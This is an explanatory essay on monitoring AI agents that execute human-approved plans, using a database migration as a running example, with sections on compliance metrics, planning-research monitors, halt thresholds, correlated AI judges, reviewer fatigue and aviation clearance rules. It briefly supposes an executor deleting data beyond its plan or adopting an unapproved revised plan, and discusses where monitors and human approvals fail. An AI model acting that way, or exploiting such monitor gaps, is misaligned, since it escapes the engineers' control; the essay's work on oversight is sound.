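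If a hundred migrations went this way, the average compliance would be 84% under the first definition, 0% under the second and 100% under the third. If the executor had taken the same actions without announcing a new plan, the first two figures would stay the same, but the judge would count the missing step as a failure.

None of the three definitions is safe as the only rule for halting. An executor that completed all six steps in order and also deleted the company's invoices would pass the checker. It would score 0.95 on the formulas, or 1 if the software labelled both deletions as the same kind of step. The adherence judge might flag the unplanned deletion, but it would also accept a revised plan that nobody had approved. Its designers were evaluating agents against plans the agents had made themselves. When an engineer has approved the plan, a revision announced by the executor should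 count as a request, and the original plan should remain the standard until the engineer agrees to the change.

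## Checking that the plan still fits the world

When a colleague creates the new table early, the executor has done nothing wrong, but the approved plan no longer describes the remaining work because it assumed the table didn't exist yet. The trace alone doesn't distinguish this from a run in which the executor deviated from the plan by skipping a step.

The colleague's change was helpful, but other changes cause *plan invalidation*, meaning the remaining steps would no longer reach the goal. In the migration, customers use the old table until the fifth step, so they can add rows to it after the executor has checked the counts. If the executor then switches the application and deletes the old table as instructed, those rows are lost, and the backup is too old to contain them. The trace still matches the plan, so its alignment score is 1. An executor that stopped to copy and check the rows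 again would save them, but its score would be 0.86.

Limits on operating conditions catch these changes only if the engineer thought to list them. Planning researchers have instead looked for ways to derive the list from the plan.

### Checks before, after and between steps

The simplest monitor tests an action's preconditions just before it runs and its effects just afterwards. Reece and Tate, in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*, pointed out that this can catch problems late, because a plan may not need an action's effect until days later. Suppose an automatic clean-up deletes the migration's backup while the rows are being copied. The next step that lists the backup as a precondition is the plan's deletion step, so the monitor would not detect the loss until the application had moved to the new table.

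Reece and Tate's solution uses causal links, which record that one step establishes a condition a later step needs. The planner sends the links with the plan, and each becomes a monitor that checks its condition from the first step to the second. If the first step worked but the condition fails before the second, something outside the plan must have interfered. The system can then run another action to restore the condition, ask the planner for a repair, or abandon the task if there is too little time for a repair. Restoring the condition may disrupt other steps. The monitors also react only to what the system learns about the world, so a lost backup goes unnoticed unless something checks for it.

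Causal links can also reveal unnecessary steps. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2024) describes a robot that has to collect two objects from different rooms. If someone hands it the second object, the link for grasping that object is no longer needed. The software removes the grasp, then the preparation for it, then the trip to the room. It ignores changes that affect no link. In the migration, the colleague's table would likewise make the creation step unnecessary. But the condition "the new table exists" is true even if the table has the wrong columns, so the engineer has to define the condition carefully before letting the executor skip anything.

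### Triangle tables

Execution monitoring goes back to a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes two of the robot's programs. STRIPS made plans, and PLANEX supervised their execution. PLANEX had to determine whether the work so far had produced the expected results, which part of the plan would finish the task, and whether that part could run in the current state.

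It used a *triangle table*, which shows where each condition comes from and which step needs it. For the last two steps of the migration, the table would look like this:

| Needed by | Already true before the switch | Made true by the switch | Made true by the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switch** | New table holds every record; row counts compared | | |
| **Deletion** | Old table exists; backup exists | Application reads the new table | |
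| **Goal** | New table holds every record; backup exists | Application reads the new table | Old table is gone |

To check whether the plan can continue from the deletion, PLANEX would take the deletion's row and every row below it, leaving out the last column because the deletion itself will supply that condition. The remaining block is called a *kernel*. If every condition in it is true, the rest of the plan will work, assuming the actions have their usual effects.

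After each action, PLANEX tested the kernels from the goal backwards and ran the step belonging to the first true one. This let it skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If no kernel was true, STRIPS made a new plan. In an imaginary example, the robot is supposed to push a box to a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. PLANEX detects that this box is suitable and continues the plan.

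### Working backwards from the goal

Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, showed that triangle tables and several later methods are forms of *goal regression*. Regression works out what must be true before an action so that a given condition will hold after it. For a simple action *a*, let PRE(a) be the facts it needs, ADD(a) the facts it makes true and DEL(a) the facts it makes false. If ψ is the set of facts required afterwards, then

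R(ψ, a) = (ψ \ ADD(a)) ∪ PRE(a), provided that DEL(a) ∩ ψ = ∅.

The formula removes the facts that the action supplies and adds the facts that it needs. If the action destroys a fact in ψ, no starting state will work. The formula comes from *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011). The printed version also requires ψ to contain everything the action adds, but this would rule out any action with an unneeded side effect.

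For the migration, the calculation starts with the goal. The deletion supplies "the old table is gone", so that fact drops out. The deletion needs the old table, a backup and an application that reads the new table, so those facts stay or come in. Repeating this for each earlier step gives the following conditions:

| Point in the plan | What must be true for the remaining steps to work |
|---|---|
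| Before the backup | The old table exists |
| Before the creation | The old table and a backup exist |
| Before the copying | The old table, a backup and the new table exist |
| Before the check | The old table and a backup exist, and the new table holds every record |
| Before the switch | The same as before the check, and the executor has compared the row counts |
| Before the deletion | The same as before the check, and the application reads the new table |
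| At the end | A backup exists, the new table holds every record, the application reads it, and the old table is gone |

If customers add rows after the check, "the new table holds every record" becomes false. This rules out the last four lines, so the latest point from which the plan still works is just before the copying step. The executor should copy the rows again, check them, switch the application to the new table and delete the old one. If the engineer also requires the backup to hold every record, only the first line is true and the executor must start with a new backup.

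A monitor that tested only whether the executor had compared the counts would let the switch go ahead despite the new rows. The monitor needs to test the condition that the comparison was meant to establish.

PLANEX would have returned to the copying on its own. Under an approved plan, the executor could do this only if the engineer permitted it. For example, the engineer could let it return to the latest point whose conditions hold, provided it repeats only steps marked safe to repeat.

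Jumping forward is riskier. If a fault switches the application before the check, PLANEX could find every condition for the deletion true and skip the check, unless the check is one of those conditions.

### Changes between a check and an action

Copying the rows again may not be enough, because customers can add more while the executor is working. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

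In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this flaw in 66 tasks for AI agents, each requiring at least two actions. In 56 of them, a later action relied on something an earlier one had read, which could have changed in between. In a simulated workplace chat system, merging the two actions reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that later work found the same flaw in ten open-source web-browsing agents, where a page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

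A shorter gap makes an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out. For the migration, it would be safer to block customer writes to the old table from before the final copy until the application has switched, so that the row count can't go out of date. The engineer has to approve this pause, which must fit within the five minutes of downtime that the envelope allows.

### Plans with several permitted orders

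A monitor that checks only one sequence of steps can reject a plan that would still work in another order. Suppose the company plans to move three unrelated tables in order, and before the executor starts, a colleague moves the second and removes the original. No point in the planned sequence matches the current state, because the executor can't move the second table again and hasn't yet moved the first. But the current state does match a sequence that starts with the second table, so the executor could still complete the plan by moving the first and third.

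Muise and colleagues call a partial-order plan *viable* if, in at least one of its permitted orders, the steps from some point onward would still reach the goal from the current state. Their method works backward from the goal through the plan to find the conditions for this, without listing every order. It compiles those conditions into a decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state that leads to the next action. If several continuations would work, it chooses one with the fewest remaining steps.

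On problems from five standard planning domains, their monitor could continue in 1 to 2.5 times as many states as a monitor for a single sequence. The count includes states that could never occur, so it is only a rough guide. Checking with the decision diagram was also 2 to 17 times faster than testing the conditions one by one. Both methods were tested on the same single sequence, so the extra speed came from the diagram, not from flexible ordering.

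The advantage was larger on problems that the researchers designed to have few ordering constraints. In one set, they made a random fact false at every step. The partial-order monitor always reached the goal, while the single-sequence monitor's chance of reaching it fell towards zero as the plans grew longer. However, the sequence they tested put each important pair of steps in the less helpful order, and a sequence with the better order would always have succeeded. Flexible ordering also takes more computation, because a plan with *k* independent steps has 2^k − 1 conditions to store. This became unwieldy above about 15 steps.

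This method would add little for the customer table alone. Both permitted orders have the same starting condition, that the old table exists, so any state that allows one also allows the other.

### A valid plan that is no longer the best

After a change, a plan may still reach the goal but no longer be the best way to reach it. Fritz and McIlraith developed a monitor that checks for this too. While searching for a plan, the planner saves the alternatives it considers and the facts that determine their costs. When something unexpected happens, the monitor recalculates only the costs and preconditions that mention a changed fact.

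In their example, a shopper plans to buy goods at one of two markets. If the shopper needs more goods than expected, the other market may become the better choice because its lower prices outweigh the longer drive. The monitor ignores price changes at markets that appear in none of the saved plans, because those changes make no difference.

The researchers tested the monitor on 2,574 changes to problems of this kind. Each change either multiplied a number, such as a price, by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, or reversed a true-or-false fact. The monitor confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. It triggered replanning in the other 684, but in 340 of these the old plan was still optimal. It therefore raised a false alarm in 16% of the cases in which the plan was still optimal. On average, it was 209 times faster than replanning from scratch. The researchers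 also proved that, if the model is accurate, the monitor never continues with a plan that has stopped being optimal.

When an approved plan is no longer optimal, the executor usually has reason to send a message but not to halt. The engineer approved a particular plan, so an executor that switches to a newly available copying tool without asking may be departing from it, even if the new tool is faster. Invalidity is more urgent, because continuing can't achieve the plan's purpose and may destroy something.

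### Conditions that depend on other conditions

A monitor often can't observe a condition directly. "A usable backup exists", for example, may depend on the file being intact, the storage being reachable and the company still having the key. Planning languages can express such dependencies as *axioms*, rules that derive one fact from others. Regression then has to determine which underlying facts the monitor should watch.

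Little and Muise (2026) do this approximately in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*. For each point in the plan, their method starts with the facts that the rules may depend on and drops each one in turn if the next step still works without it. The plan will work if the remaining facts hold, but it might also work if some of them don't. If the company has two usable backups, for instance, the method may keep only the fact that one of them is usable. Losing that backup would trigger a call for a new plan even though the other was still available.

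The researchers tested eight domains. In the six that allowed this method, the monitor could ignore an average of 25% to 73% of the underlying variables, depending on the domain. They then simulated 10,000 runs of each problem, changing one variable at a random step in each run, and counted how often the plan could resume from some point. The rate ranged from 0.25% to 71.6% on the smallest problem in each domain and from 0.19% to 48.3% on the largest. The researchers conclude that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half the time, but only two of these 16 rates are above 50%. With an approved plan, the system would have to go back to the engineer whenever it couldn't resume, so these rates would cause frequent interruptions.

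### Choosing which conditions to watch

Some checks are expensive. Comparing every record in two large tables takes computing power, and a full test restore takes time. Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, a paper first presented in 2000, treats each check as a purchase of information. In the simplest case, the value of checking a condition just before step B is

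value = Pr(B) × (v(π_B) − v(π_fail)).

Pr(B) is the probability that the condition has failed by then. The other terms are the value of the best alternative if the monitor detects the failure, and the value of the result if the executor encounters it without warning. The check is worthwhile if its value exceeds that of the time and resources it takes.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that customers have added rows since the last comparison. Copying them again would cost $50, while reconstructing them after the deletion would cost $5,000. A new comparison is therefore worth 0.05 × ($5,000 − $50) = $247.50, far more than the $10 it would cost. If a problem would be easy to repair later, checking for it may not be worth even $1.

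The timing of a report also matters. In Boutilier's example of a driver whose route may be blocked by traffic, knowing about a jam hours in advance is of little use if it may clear and the driver can still turn off later. The report is most useful before the last good alternative disappears, which in the migration means before the deletion.

The full model also allows for unreliable reports and for checking again later. It needs estimates of how often each condition fails, how accurate the checks are, and what the outcomes are worth at every point in the plan. Solving it exactly for one three-step plan took 2.7 hours. Boutilier's approximation, which handles each condition separately and then combines the answers, took under six seconds on the same plan. Its decisions were within 5% of the optimal value on average, although the worst were about 14% to 17% below it. The approximation took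 about four hours on a 400-step plan.

The approximation assumes that conditions fail independently, which is a poor assumption if the backup is on the same disk as the old table. Boutilier considers it critical for many applications to extend the approximation to linked failures.

### Supplying a model for plans in ordinary language

All these methods need to know what each action requires and changes, which an instruction such as "copy the rows" doesn't specify. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025), a survey of robots that use formal planning, divides the usual objection to modeling actions this way into two parts. The first is that writing models takes time and expertise. Wertheim and Brafman consider this a minor problem because many users can share a model and language models are getting better at producing them. They take the second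 part more seriously, which is that no manageable model can capture everything that matters. They suggest planning again when an observation is unexpected, but this doesn't help if the surprise is an irreversible loss.

Experts still write some of these models by hand, as in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025), but others are trying to automate the work. In *Contract2Tool* (2026), Babu and Iyer had language models infer a "contract" for each tool an agent can use, stating what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The best contracts drew on both the tool's documentation and records of the system's state before and after each call. The researchers used the contracts to choose which tools to show an agent at each step. On 102 tasks with a library of 100 artificial tools, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with the inferred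 contracts and 99.0% with the correct ones.

This is promising, but the contracts would not be enough to monitor the migration. They list the conditions a tool produces but not the ones it destroys, so DEL(a) would always be empty. Apart from a general "high risk" label, a monitor would have no warning that deleting the old table makes another copy impossible. The method also needs a fixed vocabulary of conditions, which somebody has to define for each new setting.

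Tool descriptions alone seem to be a poor guide to which steps need checking. Lilienthal and Hong asked GPT-4o to use them to identify pairs of actions in which the second might rely on outdated information. The detector caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in their benchmark and 14% of those their own agent planned. They blame missing context, since a description doesn't show what the user asked for or why the agent is calling the tool.

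Two recent systems use contracts while an agent is working. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes software that checks an action's preconditions against its current record of the world before running the action. For actions that carry out the requested operations, a language model then reviews the evidence and labels the result supported, contradicted or unknown. Before the deletion, a monitor should treat "unknown" like "contradicted".

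The second system, *Soteria* (2026), responds differently to the two events from the start of this section. When a model tries to skip a required check, the software blocks the call, lists the permitted actions and lets the model try again. When a permitted action runs but doesn't have the effect specified in the contract, the software aborts the run, because the contract must be wrong. The second response suits the migration too. If a copy command reports success but rows are missing, the executor may have followed its instructions perfectly, and telling it to follow them more closely won't help.

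Asking the executor whether its plan still works is a weak substitute for checking the plan against a model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared plans and actions from language-model systems with a formal model that the systems had no access to. It found little evidence that prompting methods or agent designs gave the systems planning competence.

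Checking each step can also miss damage that appears later. *SIMMER* (2026) tests cooking plans by checking every action's preconditions, then inspects the food at the end for contamination or undercooking. A plan can pass all the step checks and still fail the inspection. The migration's equivalent is a new table with damaged names that the application can still read. To guard against this, the engineer could state what must be true immediately before the deletion: the old table is locked, the new one matches it record for record, and the backup has passed a test restore. That would be enough, without modeling every database command.

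## Setting the tolerance for a halt

A monitor often can't be certain that one of these conditions has failed. Two tables may appear to differ because the copy is faulty, or only because the two servers store dates in different formats. The engineer has to decide how much suspicion justifies stopping the work.

### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

Let *h* be the cost of a needless halt, *m* the cost of a missed deviation and *p* the probability that the executor is deviating. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*h*, since the halt is wasted only if nothing is wrong. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pm*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

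*p* > *h* / (*h* + *m*).

If a needless halt costs $20 of the engineer's time and a missed deviation costs $2,000 to repair, the monitor should stop the executor whenever the probability of a deviation exceeds 20/2,020, or about 1%. It should therefore stop the executor even when there is a 98% chance that nothing is wrong.

The formula assumes that a halt prevents all the damage, that a justified halt does no harm, and that the monitor can only stop the work or let it continue. If a halt would prevent only half the damage, the threshold rises to about 2%. The formula also needs accurate probabilities. When a monitor rates a hundred actions at 1%, about one should turn out to be a deviation, but an AI model's stated confidence may not be that reliable. The formula also treats each halt separately, although an engineer who has just dealt with forty needless halts may not look closely at the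 next one.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) studied 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan penalized letting through an action that the monitor should have blocked 50 times as heavily as asking a person about a safe one. An AI model scored each action's risk, but the scores separated dangerous actions from safe ones so poorly that catching every dangerous action meant asking about nearly every safe one too. The policy with the lowest penalty was therefore to send almost everything to a person.

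### Rare deviations and wrong flags

When deviations are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly wrong flags. Suppose an executor takes 10,000 actions and 50 are deviations. A monitor that catches 90% of deviations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions will raise 45 correct flags and about 498 wrong ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct.

If wrong flags are cut to 0.5% of harmless actions, about 95 flags remain, and 47% of them are correct. Catching every deviation without reducing the wrong flags would add only five correct flags and raise the share of flags that are correct from 8% to 9%.

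A monitor that is right 8% of the time sounds useless, but 8% is well above the 1% threshold. With the same costs as before, it is much better than no monitor:

| | Wrong flags | Missed deviations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 50 | $100,000 |
| 5% of harmless actions flagged | 498 | 5 | $19,950 |
| 0.5% of harmless actions flagged | 50 | 5 | $10,995 |

Reducing wrong flags usually means missing more deviations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage checker. The first stage, a quick filter instructed to lean towards blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of a set of actions that had gone too far. The second stage reasoned about the flagged actions, which reduced wrong flags to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%.

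The filter alone would cost about $23,500 per 10,000 actions at the costs and deviation rate above, and the two stages together would cost about $17,800. The second stage saves money only if a missed deviation costs less than about 155 needless halts. For deleting the customer table, the engineer should probably accept the extra wrong flags and use the filter alone. But the break-even point is uncertain because the miss rates come from only 52 actions.

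### Voting among monitors

Designers of industrial safety systems have the same problem. A *spurious trip* is an automatic shutdown when nothing is wrong, and it can halt production for hours. One remedy is to install several sensors and shut the plant down only when enough of them report a fault. A two-of-three system, for example, requires a fault report from at least two of its three sensors.

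Suppose each monitor misses 10% of deviations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, and the monitors make their mistakes independently. A two-of-three vote then catches a deviation with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. The other figures come from similar calculations, and the costs again cover 10,000 actions:

| Rule for halting | Deviations missed | Harmless actions flagged | Total cost |
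|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 5% | $19,950 |
| One of two | 1% | 9.75% | $20,403 |
| Two of two | 19% | 0.25% | $19,498 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.73% | $4,243 |

With two monitors, an engineer can reduce missed hazards only by accepting more needless shutdowns, or the reverse. Two-of-three voting, which halts the plant when at least two of three monitors call for it, reduces both. This explains its appeal in plants where explosions and shutdowns are both expensive.

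The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Physical sensors often fail for separate reasons, though a shared power supply or a calibration mistake can affect them all. AI monitors have much more in common, including similar training data and often the same unclear plan.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in the main test, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

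*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

The effect on the two-of-three rule depends on how the errors coincide. Suppose, for example, that the three monitors give identical answers 39.1% of the time and judge independently otherwise, which produces the same correlation. They would then miss 5.6% of deviations and flag 2.4% of harmless actions, at a total cost of about $10,400. The rule would still do better than one monitor, but it would lose much of its advantage.

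Voting can even reduce accuracy if one monitor is much better than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Checking for agreement can't expose such mistakes because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, an internally consistent error common to all the models leaves no contradiction to find.

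Combining monitors makes more sense when they look at different evidence. In the experiment by Setia and colleagues, one judge read the trace and the other inspected the affected systems. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 11 of the 127 harms. Both actually missed 18, so their mistakes still overlapped, but much less than those of the nine judges. For the migration, a program that compares the tables would be a better second monitor than another language model reading the same log.

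### The effect of nuisance alarms on people

The savings from a monitor with many wrong flags depend on someone examining every flag carefully. The standard ISA-18.2 and the guide EEMUA 191, both widely used for industrial alarms, treat about one alarm every ten minutes as a reasonable long-term load for an operator. At that rate, an operator would need about 90 hours to work through the 543 flags and about 16 hours for the 95 flags.

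Operators who receive many alarms tend to stop treating them as warnings. Hospitals have had this problem for decades. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) cites a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false.

Users of coding agents seem to react similarly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most requests are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from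 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product that the comparison supports. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so developers may do better in real projects. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these requests. Only 47.7% of survey respondents said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they were more attentive to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People apparently concentrate on requests that look dangerous, which helps only if the request makes the danger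 visible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without revealing what it would do to the files.

Fewer approval requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the agent's task. Participants who decided on every action approved the out-of-task ones 40.3% of the time. Another group first wrote standing rules about spending, sending, deleting and private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw fewer requests, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-task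 actions they were asked about. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, and some approvals may reflect what people wanted. The agent asked 31 participants in this group whether it could phone the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them said yes.

Turan simulated how fatigue would affect the best threshold. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. The simulation assumes this pattern of fatigue, so it can't show that real reviewers tire at this rate, but it shows that a lower threshold can let more harm through, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

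### Responses short of a halt

An engineer can reserve halts for serious cases by giving the monitor milder responses. It can log an event for later, notify the engineer while work continues, ask about one action and hold it until the engineer replies, or halt the whole run. For the migration, these might apply as follows:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The executor repeats a failed backup | Log |
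| Copying falls behind schedule | Notify |
| The new server needs a third restart | Ask |
| The executor tries to delete something other than the customer table | Halt |

The same cost comparison applies to these responses. Suppose asking costs $5 and the engineer recognises 80% of the deviations the monitor asks about, while a halt leads to a thorough investigation that finds them all. With the earlier costs, the monitor should carry on when the probability of deviation is below about 0.3%, ask between 0.3% and 3.6%, and halt above that. If the engineer recognises only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, asking is never the cheapest response, so the monitor should either carry on or halt.

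Claude Code uses a different intermediate response. When its checker blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. Anthropic chose this because even a 0.4% rate of wrong flags adds up over a long session. If each wrong flag ended the session and flags were independent, about 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions would end needlessly. Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These limits matter because an executor looking for another route may find a dangerous one that the checker misses.

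A person can also do more than approve or reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can hand control back to a person, who may change an action's details before it runs. An engineer could use this to correct the name of a backup location without stopping the migration.

Measurements that hover around a limit need other remedies. A *dead band* sets separate levels for raising and clearing an alarm. If the monitor notifies the engineer when the old server's load reaches 90%, it might not do so again until the load has fallen below 80% and risen back to 90%. A delay can also help, such as waiting until the load has stayed above 90% for a minute. Neither is suitable for the deletion, which could finish before the delay ended.

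Small risks can accumulate over a run. If each of 100 actions has an independent 0.5% chance of being a deviation, none reaches the 1% threshold for a halt, but there is a 39% chance that at least one is a deviation. Stopping before each action would still delay the work too much. A single comparison of the tables after the hundredth action could find several kinds of damage at once, provided the executor hasn't yet done anything irreversible. The monitor also needs a history of the run because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it.

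### Deciding whether an alert is worth sending

Wilkins and colleagues built monitors that compared incoming reports with a plan, for army units and for teams of robots. They distinguished the value of a piece of information from the value of interrupting someone with it. Information has little value if the commander already knows it, and even important information may not justify an interruption while the commander is dealing with something more urgent. Old information can still justify an alert if the commander may have forgotten it and is about to make a decision that depends on it.

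The army system had adjustable tolerances. By default, it ignored delays under 30 seconds and position errors under 150 metres, though a mission that needed close coordination could use tighter limits. After warning about a friendly unit, it suppressed similar warnings about that unit for 120 seconds. An alert more than 12 minutes old could no longer suppress a new one, because the commander might have forgotten it.

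The plan also helped remove nuisance alerts. Friendly units are often within range of each other's weapons, so warning about every such pair would have overwhelmed the commander. Instead, the system used the boundaries the plan gave each unit and warned when one unit entered another's area within weapons range.

The researchers and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts in their main test were unwanted, but the battalion commander's system still issued 73 alerts in the last 90 minutes, or about eight every ten minutes. That is a heavy load by the industrial guideline, so a monitor can overwhelm an engineer even when nearly all its alerts are useful.

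### When a deviation justifies a new plan

Stopping to replan can also do harm. BAE Systems' *Probabilistic Deviation Detection and Optimal Thresholds* (2014) describes a US Air Force-funded project on this problem, which used the strategy game StarCraft as a stand-in for military operations. An early version of the planning system replanned at every update and suffered from "thrashing", in which it kept changing plans without completing the preparations for any of them. This left its forces defenceless.

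The new monitor compared the number of units and buildings on each side with the number the plan predicted. For each type, experts specified how much a difference mattered. Having a few too few workers might mean little, while missing a few expensive battleships could be serious. The monitor combined these judgements into

∏ Pr(*D*ᵢ | on plan) / Pr(*D*ᵢ | off plan),

where *D*ᵢ is the observed number of type *i*. A low value is evidence of deviation, and the system asked for a new plan when the value fell past a threshold. Multiplying the terms assumes that the numbers are independent, which BAE Systems acknowledged may not be true. A shortage of money, for instance, could reduce several kinds of unit at once and make one problem look like several.

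The engineers looked for the best threshold by playing games at different settings. The system won 13 of 22 games with the new monitor, compared with 10 of 26 when it kept its original plan throughout. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and BAE Systems did not claim that its monitor was clearly better than other ways of deciding when to replan. Some apparent deviations came from faulty counting, and changing the threshold is a poor way to fix that. The part of the system that carried out the plan did not count soldiers inside bunkers and trained replacements for them, while the monitor counted both groups.

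The project also found that the benefit of replanning depends heavily on having a better plan available, and this applies to an approved AI plan too. If the engineer can't review a revision until morning, halting at midnight loses a night's work, so a minor departure may not justify a halt.

### Harm from stopping midway

A single value for *h* is also misleading because the cost of stopping changes during the migration. Suppose the executor blocks customer writes to the old table while it makes the final copy and switches the application. A halt during this pause prevents customers from placing orders whether or not the monitor's suspicion is correct. If a justified halt costs as much as a needless one, the threshold becomes *h*/*m*. With some invented but plausible costs, it varies widely:

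| Point in the migration | Cost of stopping | Cost of a missed deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, with customers still using the old table | $20 | $2,000 | 1% |
| Customer writes blocked | $500 | $2,000 | 25% |
| After the switch, before the deletion | $20 | $50,000 | 0.04% |

A 20% chance of deviation while writes are blocked is below the 25% threshold, but the monitor still shouldn't ignore it. It should have a better option than freezing the executor where it is. If the switch hasn't started, the executor can unblock the old table and then stop. If the switch is partly complete, the approved plan should specify whether to finish or reverse it.

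The executor may also be unable to clean up after a halt. When Claude Code runs without a user present and reaches its limit on blocked actions, Anthropic's software terminates the process. If that happened during the migration's pause, customers could remain locked out until somebody noticed. If the executor stops responding, a separate program should therefore check which table the application is using and then restore access.

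Between the switch and the deletion, stopping is much safer because the application is already using the new table and the old one still exists. But while the work is halted, a forgotten reporting program could keep reading the old table and produce outdated figures, and the company has to protect two copies of its customers' data. These problems get worse if nobody returns to the work, so the plan should name someone to do so and set a deadline.

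The 0.04% threshold is too low for a monitor to apply by estimating probabilities. If 0.5% of actions are deviations, the risk is already above the threshold before the monitor looks at any evidence. The engineer should therefore schedule a stop before the deletion in every migration, and let the executor continue only after the tables match and the backup passes its test restore.

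## Emergency departures in air traffic control

Unlike the migration, which can pause before the deletion until the engineer replies, an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its pilot asks for instructions. Aviation therefore has detailed rules about when a pilot may depart from an approved plan without asking and what the pilot must do afterwards.

### Clearances

A pilot files a flight plan, and a controller replies with a *clearance*, which authorises the aircraft to proceed under stated conditions such as a route and an altitude. The conditions may differ from what the pilot requested. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control (ATC). In *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015), it advises pilots to read back altitudes, headings and runways so that the controller can catch a misheard number. A pilot may refuse a clearance, and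 must request an amended one if following it would break a regulation or endanger the aircraft.

A clearance is an approved plan with a named authority who can change it. Its only purpose is to prevent collisions between aircraft the controller knows about, and it doesn't permit the pilot to break other rules. An AI plan needs the same limit. Approval to delete the old customer table shouldn't override a law that requires the company to keep some of the records.

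Controllers also state when the pilot has a choice. If a clearance to descend includes the words "at pilot's discretion", the pilot may start down at any time, descend at any rate and level off on the way, but may not return to an altitude the aircraft has left. Without those words, the pilot should start down promptly and tell the controller if the aircraft can't descend at 500 feet a minute or more. The phrase explicitly grants the kind of freedom that often has to be implied in agency law.

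### Departing without permission

Aviation rules use "deviate" for any departure from a clearance, including a permitted one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* forbids a pilot to deviate unless one of three conditions holds:

- The pilot has obtained an amended clearance.
- An emergency exists.
- The pilot is responding to a collision-avoidance advisory, an automatic instruction to climb or descend away from another aircraft.

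In the last two cases, the pilot must notify the controller as soon as possible. A pilot who is uncertain about a clearance must ask for clarification immediately. This rule is stricter than agency law, which protects an agent who follows a reasonable but mistaken reading. If a controller gives an aircraft priority in an emergency, the controller's facility can demand a detailed report within 48 hours, even if the pilot broke no rule.

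The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot the final authority on the aircraft's operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". If the cabin loses pressure, for example, the pilot may descend at once without a clearance, but may not take an unrelated shortcut. The FAA can ask the pilot for a written report of the deviation.

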